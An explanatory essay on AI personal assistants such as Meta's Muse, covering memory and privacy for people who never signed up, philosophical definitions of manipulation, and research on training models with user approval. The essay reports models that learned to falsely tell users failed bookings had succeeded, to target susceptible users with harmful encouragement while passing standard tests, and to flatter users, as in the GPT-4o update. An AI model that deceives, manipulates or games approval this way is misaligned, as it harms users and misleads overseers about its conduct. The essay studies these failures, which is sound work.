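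Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) reports that Muse records details such as house moves, shared savings goals, birthdays and past arguments when it finds evidence of them. Business Today adds "tension and alliance" between the user and other people. Muse's instructions are to rely on evidence and to leave a gap rather than invent a detail. This protects people from false entries, but a true entry can do Owen more harm than a false one.

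Daniel Roberts, a spokesman for Meta, told WIRED that any agent needs context about its users and the people around them in order to help. For example, it might recognise that an invoice comes from a plumber the user hired before, or remember which flowers a partner likes. Meta's launch announcement gives another example, in which Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. Joshi accepted that chatbots commonly store basic social facts, but found the design striking given Meta's history and its access to social media data.

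Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide asked her own Muse what it had collected. It had recorded her job, home town and three children, described the household as a "soccer family", and had no names for anyone outside it. Caswell had connected few accounts, and her test shows that the pages can stay nearly empty when the user shares little. How much Muse holds on Owen therefore depends largely on how much access Nadia gives it.

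Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent may expose non-users' private data*, warned that there is no way to opt out, which is true for non-users, but the article's headline about possible spying went further than the evidence. Caswell points out that nothing in the files shows that Meta assembles one central profile of each non-user. Meta says it keeps each user's data in a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in its cloud, which other users and their agents can't reach. If ten of Owen's friends use Muse, there may be ten partial pages about him.

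According to Meta's documents, as described in Arab48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026), company policies restrict employees' access to the data on that machine, but the current design does not prevent Meta from getting in when it needs to support, secure or run the service. An encrypted version that would lock Meta out is due later in 2026. By default, Meta can also use conversations and records of completed tasks to train its models after removing basic identifying details. Users can turn this off, so Nadia, not Owen, decides whether Meta can train on a conversation that quotes his email.

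Some of what an assistant learns leaves the individual machine. Business Today reports that Muse's instructions let agents share lessons stripped of identifying details, including which types of nudge are persuasive. Such a lesson could help Meta's software influence people like Nadia even if it reveals nothing about her personally. Experiments can test whether detailed knowledge of a person makes an AI more persuasive.

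### When the right fact reaches the wrong person

Owen sent his messages to Nadia, so it would be odd to call them secret, but he might still object. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, *contextual integrity*, explains why. As *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises it, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, given people's roles and purposes and the norms that govern them. The account does not sort facts into public and private.

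*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) divides a norm of this kind into five parts: the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the subject, and the terms on which the information moves. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. In Owen's case the information concerns his work plans, he is both sender and subject, Nadia is the recipient, and the terms are roughly those of friends talking. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to draft a note to their manager about staffing the autumn project, and the assistant adds that Owen may be leaving. The assistant used only facts available to Nadia, but the recipient is now the manager, and the terms are no longer those of friends talking.

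It is harder to say whether the flow was already wrong when the assistant read the thread. No new recipient has appeared if the assistant is just a tool, like the search box in Nadia's mail. But if the provider can read the data or train on it, the provider looks much more like a recipient that Owen didn't choose. Encryption that kept Meta from reading the data would strengthen the view that the assistant is just a tool, but it would do nothing about the note to the manager.

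Mireshghallah and colleagues built the CIMemories benchmark in 2025 to test for this sort of mistake, and *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains how it works. The benchmark places detailed, invented user profiles in a model's memory, then sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels mark whether each fact is appropriate to share in each task. Medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application. The labels also mark the facts that a task needs, so a model can't score well by revealing nothing.

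*Mitigating Over-Personalization* found that, in the worst case, leading models of the time leaked 69% of the facts they should have withheld. The profiles were synthetic, but the result suggests that the models had trouble judging what a task called for. Part of the difficulty may be that memory systems often supply their notes as one flat list and leave the model to work out which are relevant. A note that reads "Owen asked about notice periods" no longer records the setting that made the remark confidential.

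Small risks also accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) follows a small open model, Qwen3-4B, through a sequence of CIMemories tasks and counts the share of facts that it has ever leaked. After 48 tasks the share was about 26%. If every task carried the same independent chance $p$ of leaking a given fact, the share after $n$ tasks would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

and a share of 26% after 48 tasks implies that $p$ is only about 0.6%. An assistant that protects each fact more than 99% of the time on each task would thus still leak a quarter of them within weeks of ordinary use. At the same rate, the share would pass 70% after 200 tasks. Real leaks are unlikely to be this even, since some facts are more tempting than others, but the calculation shows why a short test can make an assistant look safer than it is.

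In the same paper, a training method designed to teach the model which facts suit which setting kept the share below 5% over the same 48 tasks, while an earlier method had only brought it down to about 21%. So training can at least partly fix the failure in a small model tested on invented profiles.

*Privacy Collapse* finds that harmless-looking extra training, such as tuning a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at judging what to keep private. In one of its examples, a model tuned in this way mentions a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application. A provider that updates its assistant to be more forthcoming might therefore accidentally undo earlier privacy work.

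An assistant can misjudge when to mention sensitive information even if it shares that information only with the user it concerns. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) covers ordinary requests in which the assistant holds a relevant but sensitive memory and nothing in the conversation invites it to bring the memory up. For example, someone who asks for dinner ideas may not want to hear about the eating disorder she mentioned in the spring. But an assistant that ignored the memory altogether could also do harm, for instance by suggesting a strict diet, which a tactful friend would avoid doing without explaining why.

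### "It's mostly trivial, and you can delete it"

In the ChatGPT study, 93% of memories contained nothing in the law's special categories, and much of the psychological content was preferences and goals. But 54% of the people with memories had at least one entry in a special category. As with medical records, most entries are mundane and people worry about the few sensitive ones. A larger store will tend to contain more of them.

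Muse users can also open and edit the files that hold its memory, disconnect services, or wipe the memory entirely. Most advertising systems have never offered this much control. These controls work well for correcting a stated fact that is wrong or out of date, such as an old address.

It works less well when the user wants to delete something. According to Business Today, TIME found that asking Muse to forget a fact does not necessarily remove the original message that contained it, and that Muse is instructed not to highlight the difference to users. This matters most for inferences, because a system can draw the same conclusion again from the same evidence. If Nadia deletes the note that Owen may be job-hunting but leaves the thread in place, the next hourly update could restore the note. Removing one clue may not be enough either. Without Owen's question about notice, the odds in the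 earlier example fall from 80:9 to 8:9, which still leaves a 47% probability that he is job-hunting.

Dash and colleagues propose an earlier intervention, a tool called Attribution Shield that warns the user what a message might reveal and suggests a less personal version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. In a small test on about 36 messages, nearly all the rewritten versions revealed less about the user, and the researchers judged that around nine in ten were still as useful. The tool suits a person who types questions into a chatbot, but it doesn't help with an assistant that reads the inbox, because other people wrote most of the text there.

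The defence mostly fails for those other people. Infobae notes that the person who installed Muse controls its memory, not the people it profiles. Owen can't inspect a page he doesn't know about, or correct it if Muse has confused him with another Owen. Privacy law may give him some claim against the company, but in practice he depends on Nadia to look after his interests, and hers may differ. She might want his job, for example, which would make the note about his plans especially useful to her.

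## When does an assistant's influence count as manipulation?

An assistant can't give advice without influencing its user. When it suggests hotels, it has to list one first and leave out most of what it knows, and either choice can change which hotel the user books. The same is true of human advisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them 90% of people survive it than if told 10% die. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to say one of them first.

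*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or chooses through any communication, fair or unfair. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about how to recognise it.

### Four cases

Suppose that Nadia has now used her assistant for a year, and that it does the following:

- Nadia has asked it to help her spend less on takeaway food. When she opens a delivery app on a Thursday night, it reminds her of this and of the trip she is saving for.
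- She asks for a hotel in Leeds. It puts its own pick first and, below that, a hotel that paid for the place, with a label saying so.
- She is choosing home insurance. It knows from old messages that a burglary still frightens her, and it recommends the dearer of two policies by citing three true facts about local break-ins. It doesn't mention that the cheaper policy also covers burglary.
- She used to love camping. It suggests weekend trips, each slightly more luxurious than the last, and she approves every one. By the end of the year she can't stand tents.

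### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They think manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy.

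The insurance advice fits this definition well. Nadia can read the three facts, but she can't see that the assistant picked them to match her fear. The hotel doesn't fit, because the label discloses the payment. The reminder doesn't fit either, as long as she knows why it appeared. But assistants such as Muse can learn which prompts work best on a user, and at what hour. If a reminder relies on that knowledge, its influence is partly hidden even if its wording is plain. The trips are harder to classify, because Nadia sees every suggestion but not their overall direction.

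Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one example, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a marketing expert approaching thirty sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

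Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, the same conduct stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. This requirement makes the victim partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and it encourages governments to educate users when they should be restraining companies. He considers the reply that an *attempt* to hide the influence is enough to make it manipulation. That would cover the case where the target sees through a trick, but not the case of the father, who hides nothing.

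### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition. They describe four features that a definition could use:

- There is an *incentive* for a behaviour if it increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- There is *intent* if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
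- *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- There is *harm*, on one proposal they discuss, if the person would have been better off on balance without the action.

They find difficulties with all four criteria, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system may never act on an incentive to manipulate, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Nobody has an agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out will count accidental influence as manipulation. Users know almost nothing about how an AI system works, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad.

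Carroll and colleagues come closest to treating covertness as essential to manipulation. If a person knows about an influence and meaningfully accepts it, they call it persuasion, a narrower use of the word than the one here. If the person knows about it but doesn't accept it, they call it coercion. That word seems wrong for the baby adverts, because Carroll and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the adverts took no options away.

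Their approach has an advantage for machines because it separates what a system's training rewards from what anyone planned. The assistant might frighten Nadia into buying the more expensive policy because similar messages had earned high scores, even if nobody at the provider wanted that. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Using foreseeable effects seems sensible, since otherwise a provider could avoid blame by not checking what its assistant does.

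### Influence that is careless about reasons

In Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. He applies this to notifications from health apps, such as the meditation app Headspace. The company isn't manipulating users if it chose a notification because it shows them a reason to meditate. The same notification is manipulative if the company would have sent it to increase engagement whether or not it showed them a reason.

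The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two related views. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. On Renzo's view, the insurance advice could be manipulative even if the more expensive policy were better for Nadia. Both accounts still need a standard for which reasons matter, since what is prudent for a person can differ from what is moral or from what makes sense given her beliefs.

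Applied to Nadia's assistant, the three approaches give different answers:

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | All four features required (Carroll and colleagues) | Careless about reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of her goal | No, unless it secretly exploits a weakness | No, since it is open and probably helps her | Depends on why the designers chose the reminder |
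| Lists a labelled, sponsored hotel | No | No, since the label makes it open | Probably yes |
| Picks true facts to fit her fear | Yes | Yes, if training rewards it, it is part of a plan and she ends up worse off | Yes, if it picked them only because they work |
| Changes her taste in holidays | Only if it is enough to hide the direction | Unclear, since the harm is in dispute | Yes, if it cared only about getting her approval |

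They disagree most clearly about the hotel. The provider sold the second place without caring whether the listing would show Nadia a reason to stay there, and the label disclosed only the payment. Klenk accepts that his definition covers a great many commercial dealings, but replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is often permissible. This is consistent, but calling an assistant manipulative in his sense doesn't yet give a reason to object to it.

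Klenk also doubts that machines can avoid manipulating people, because most machines don't understand causes, let alone reasons. This argument is weaker now that assistants can explain reasons fluently. But if an assistant gave Nadia a reason only because reasons tend to influence her, it would still be careless in Klenk's sense.

The insurance advice can count as manipulation under all three approaches, although every fact in it is true. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. A rule against lying would not cover this kind of manipulation. Gârbacea proposes keeping facts the same for everyone but letting emphasis adapt to the user. That limit would not cover it either, because the insurance advice influences the user entirely through emphasis.

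Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation need a definition they can measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering the user towards a hidden objective. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong, and gives upselling as an example of a hidden intention. A test for hidden objectives suits the insurance advice, if a commission lies behind it, but could miss the holiday example, which may involve no hidden objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

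### Which preferences should count?

A *preference shift* occurs when an assistant's behaviour helps change what a user wants, as when Nadia lost interest in camping. She is content with her new holidays, so it's hard to say whether the assistant has harmed her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In one version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her health worries brings higher satisfaction than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

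Judging the assistant by Alice's old preferences would condemn it and seem to remove any reward for changing her. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A therapy chatbot that stuck to what a client first wanted could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. An assistant judged by old preferences can also still change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

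A user's new preferences belong to the person who has to live with the result, and she may know more than she did before. But an assistant judged only by those preferences can always pass by changing her until she approves. In another of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows him some anyway, he will come to believe them, want more, and have no complaint about what the assistant did.

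The third option is to ask what the user would endorse on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers a version of this, asking what people would want if they were better informed, and calls it a partial solution. It works for the insurance, since Nadia would presumably have turned down the more expensive policy if she had known that the cheaper one covered burglary. It works less well when someone's values change, because Nadia could be fully informed and either love camping or hate it. Someone also has to decide what counts as proper reflection. If the provider decides, or if Nadia reflects by talking to the assistant, the assistant can influence how its own conduct is judged.

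Another standard compares Nadia with the person she would have become without an assistant. But people drift into bad habits on their own, and it isn't obvious whether "without an assistant" means with a guidebook, with a friend's advice or with a rival company's product. A stricter standard would allow only conduct that every possible version of her prefers to having no assistant. That would be safe, but in some of the examples only an assistant that does nothing meets it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

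They also observe that the influence may look welcome if the story about Bob is retold with different content but the same mathematics. Similarly, if the assistant had led Nadia from package holidays to camping, many people would say that it had broadened her tastes. Comparing her preferences before and after is therefore not enough to tell whether she was manipulated, and how they changed has to count too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's judgements about allocating kidneys change over time, suggests that some later answers deserve more weight because the person has had more chance to think. In Nadia's case, it would help to know whether she could see where the suggestions were heading and whether the provider earned more from expensive trips. Both are easier to find out than what she would want after ideal reflection.

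### What consent can show

Consent matters, and people can ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. If Nadia had asked for help to enjoy more comfortable holidays, there would be little to complain about. She approved every weekend trip, but she didn't agree to lose her taste for camping, so other people may still have grounds to object.

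Her approval also became weaker evidence as the year went on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if people form preferences by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to serve. By the twentieth trip, the previous nineteen had partly shaped Nadia's "yes".

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. If they are right, Nadia's consent can't prove that the assistant didn't manipulate her, because we would first need to rule out manipulation to know that her consent was valid.

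Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. Each answer has the weaknesses of the preferences it reflects, old or new, but a mismatch between them would be a useful warning. However, a company whose income depends on the change may not welcome that warning.

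### Advertisers, friends and teachers

Another defence of assistants is that they do nothing new. Friends nag, teachers deliberately change what their pupils care about, and companies advertise. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", starting a dispute that is still unresolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, Roger Crisp argued in 1987 that uninformative advertising can be manipulative, and Michael Phillips later gathered evidence that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power.

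This defence is right that influence is not objectionable in itself, since a tutoring program that never changed what a pupil believed would be useless. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every use of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people, which doesn't entitle him to shove a job rival out of the door just as it closes.

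An assistant's influence is also harder to check than these older kinds. Anyone can read a billboard, including competitors and regulators, and a parent can ask what a teacher said in class, but an assistant advises Nadia in a private conversation. Personalised adverts raise the same difficulty. Willis, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that legal tests often ask how a reasonable person would respond, which makes little sense when a company aims a message at one individual at a particular moment of her day. Companies may also generate so many versions of an advert that they can't monitor them all or recover them later.

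Scale also matters, because a provider can bias the advice all its users receive in the same direction, by too little for any one of them to notice. A friend who likes expensive hotels influences only a few people, and their other friends have different tastes.

Nadia's friends may also remember the burglary, but they are unlikely to record which ways of mentioning it changed her mind. An assistant can keep that record and use it for years. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, describes the risk of manipulation as greatest in long-term use, because personalised influence accumulates.

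Finally, an advertiser has to get Nadia to buy something, while an assistant with access to her accounts can buy it for her. All three definitions concern influence on what a person thinks, feels or does. If, while Nadia is asleep, the assistant books the hotel that pays a commission, it hasn't clearly manipulated her, because she didn't make the decision. But it has still steered her to that hotel, and she may never learn that she could have stayed elsewhere.

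## Can an assistant learn to steer its user without anyone intending it?

Nadia's assistant could have put her off camping without anyone at the provider intending it, because training that rewards an assistant for pleasing people can also reward it for changing them so that they are easier to please.

Suppose a user values a day of home cooking at 6 and a day of takeaway at 4. If his assistant serves those tastes for ten days, it scores 60. If it pushes takeaway instead, the first two days score only 8 between them. But suppose he then gets used to takeaway and values it at 9. The remaining eight days score 72, which makes 80 in total. A system that maximises reported satisfaction therefore chooses to change the user. The result looks different if the scores come from his original tastes, or from the tastes he ends up with:

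| What the assistant does for ten days | Scored by his tastes each day | Scored by his original tastes | Scored by his tastes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him cook | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pushes takeaway | 80 | 40 | 90 |

The user sincerely rates takeaway a 9, so a provider that looked only at his ratings would think the service was improving.

The formal treatment behind the earlier examples of Alice and Bob describes this problem in general terms. Carroll and colleagues write the user's scores as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything about his state of mind that affects how he judges an outcome. The assistant's actions can change $\theta$. In slightly simplified notation, scoring by each day's tastes and scoring by the original tastes give

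$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation on day $t$, $a_t$ is what the assistant does, and $\theta_0$ is the user's state of mind at the start. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising the sum on the left, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual training of language models is closer to the last column of the table. Raters judge an answer after they have read it, when it may already have influenced them.

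Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence its user if every best-scoring strategy makes the user's tastes develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. They prove that in simple cases, where the user can switch from one state of mind to another but not back, this incentive always appears over a long enough period if the changed user gives higher average scores than the unchanged user could. In the takeaway example, three days is too short, because pushing takeaway scores 17 and cooking scores 18. Over four days, pushing takeaway scores 26 and cooking scores 24.

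### What a thumbs-up teaches

The calculation shows an incentive, but a model still has to learn the behaviour that exploits it. If training rewards a model partly for users' approval, any behaviour that tends to come before approval becomes more common, even if it doesn't help the user.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives the harmless example of a chatbot trained to earn more "love" reactions, which users often left as they ended a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye on every turn.

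In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same process could produce serious harm. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in which users talked about a personal problem, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics.

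Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users rewarded it. When the booking software failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, which they had no way to check. It also left out the dangers of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful after the same training.

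In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers, which is implausible for conversations that resemble therapy. So the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible, and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It could do this even when the background didn't describe the user as gullible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank.

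An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises approval from 40% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users, but lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. A model that never encourages the habit gets 79.2% approval overall, one that encourages it in everyone gets 11.6%, and one that encourages it only in the susceptible users gets 80.2%. Training favours the targeted approach even though the gain is just one percentage point, because approval among the other users doesn't fall. The model only needs some way to tell the two groups apart. As Williams and colleagues point out, it usually has no information about a paid rater, but a personal assistant has a detailed user model.

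The fixes worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples did little in the therapy-like conversations, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. It might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. That is harder to catch than a lie, because a friend might ask the same thing.

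Standard tests also missed much of the harm. The retrained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not show what actually produces an answer, but searching it for an admitted plan to do harm would rarely have turned one up.

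No real people took part, and the researchers call one of their set-ups unrealistic. In that set-up, the simulated user talked to the chatbot about trying something harmful, enjoyed doing it, and then rated the chatbot more highly. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiment is therefore evidence of targeted approval-seeking, but it doesn't test the slow change of taste in the takeaway example.

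### The GPT-4o update

In a milder case, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

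Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's review process had not caught the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, which made the release decision a poor check on the training.

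This is good evidence that the problem also occurs outside simulations. But it is one company's account of one update, and several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The updated model also seems to have flattered users in general, whereas the model in the experiment singled out susceptible users.

### Memory and agreement

An assistant can flatter its user more precisely if it knows what they already think. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 American college students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the students' chat history. Another model checked the advice for any statement that the person had done something wrong, a method developed on posts from a Reddit forum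 where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

Giving the models a memory profile, a short summary of the user, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, did not change significantly with either the profile or the full conversations. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations made it 25% more agreeable. Invented conversations that contained nothing about the user also made it 15% more agreeable, so some of the effect comes from having any history at all.

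Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only if the model could infer them. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least fairly well for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. An assistant with a more accurate picture of its user can therefore produce more slanted explanations, even if nobody has asked for them.

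Later work suggests that the way an assistant stores its history also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models that used a memory system than in models that read old conversations directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from conversations. One plausible reason is that a note may keep the user's mistaken claim and drop the assistant's correction. The researchers proposed two simple remedies, including the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the history.

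Memory seems to amplify sycophancy that models already show without it. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but they were still judged sycophantic about 30% of the time. The judge could see the user's stored beliefs even when the model could not, so it may have counted some chance agreement as flattery.

The evidence on long conversations is less consistent. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study by Prasad, not yet peer-reviewed, with more than 80,000 trials on six models. Conversation length reliably affected sycophancy only in the smaller models. The content of the earlier conversation mattered much more, especially whether it was mostly agreement or mostly correction. A user whose assistant has agreed with them for months may therefore be at greater risk than one who has only talked to theirs a lot.

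### What users prefer

Approval-based training would do less damage if people approved of assistants that challenged them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK each discuss a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the topic, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Each discussion lasted three to five minutes.

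Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it, although the correlations were modest, mostly between 0.15 and 0.3. Matching the participant's personality had little effect. Introverts gave the introverted model lower ratings for competence and trust than extroverts did, perhaps because neither side kept the conversation going.

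However, people's opinions moved more after they talked to a model that disagreed with them, even though they had found it less persuasive. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, and here that would count as movement towards the opposing model. But the result suggests that an assistant trained on approval would mostly confirm what people already believe. It could influence someone by preventing a change of mind as well as by causing one, and the person would be unlikely to notice.

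Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants still trusted it more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again.

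### Signs in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that a conversation leads them to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each. Claude models classified the conversations, and in a validation test over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

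Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. Anthropic puts the most common form, distorted beliefs about reality, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and BOOM's press report *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Personal assistants are meant to help with much more than software, so their rates could be higher than the overall average.

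The study also looked for signs of actual harm. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice won't go back and tell the chatbot.

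Not all of this is steering, since the total can include someone who repeatedly asks for a ready-made text message, even though Claude only did what they asked. When beliefs were involved, most often a user looked for confirmation, Claude provided it, and the user built on it. Claude rarely made things up outright. This looks more like the carelessness about reasons that Klenk describes than like a hidden plan.

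Users' ratings are the most worrying result. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their values, presumably because many regretted it. Providers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but users tend to reward an assistant for harm they don't recognise.

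In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

### Does honesty pay in the long run?

A company wants to keep its customers, and they may leave an assistant whose advice turns out badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that giving too much weight to immediate approval led to dissatisfaction over time. If so, a provider that optimised for satisfaction over months would have avoided the mistake.

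Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which this works. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today but makes her trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead doesn't, and this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Flattery could follow the same pattern. Suppose flattery scores 8 on the first day and 3 on every later day, because the user stops trusting the assistant, while honest advice scores 6 every day. Flattery scores higher on the first day, but over ten days it totals 35 and honest advice totals 60.

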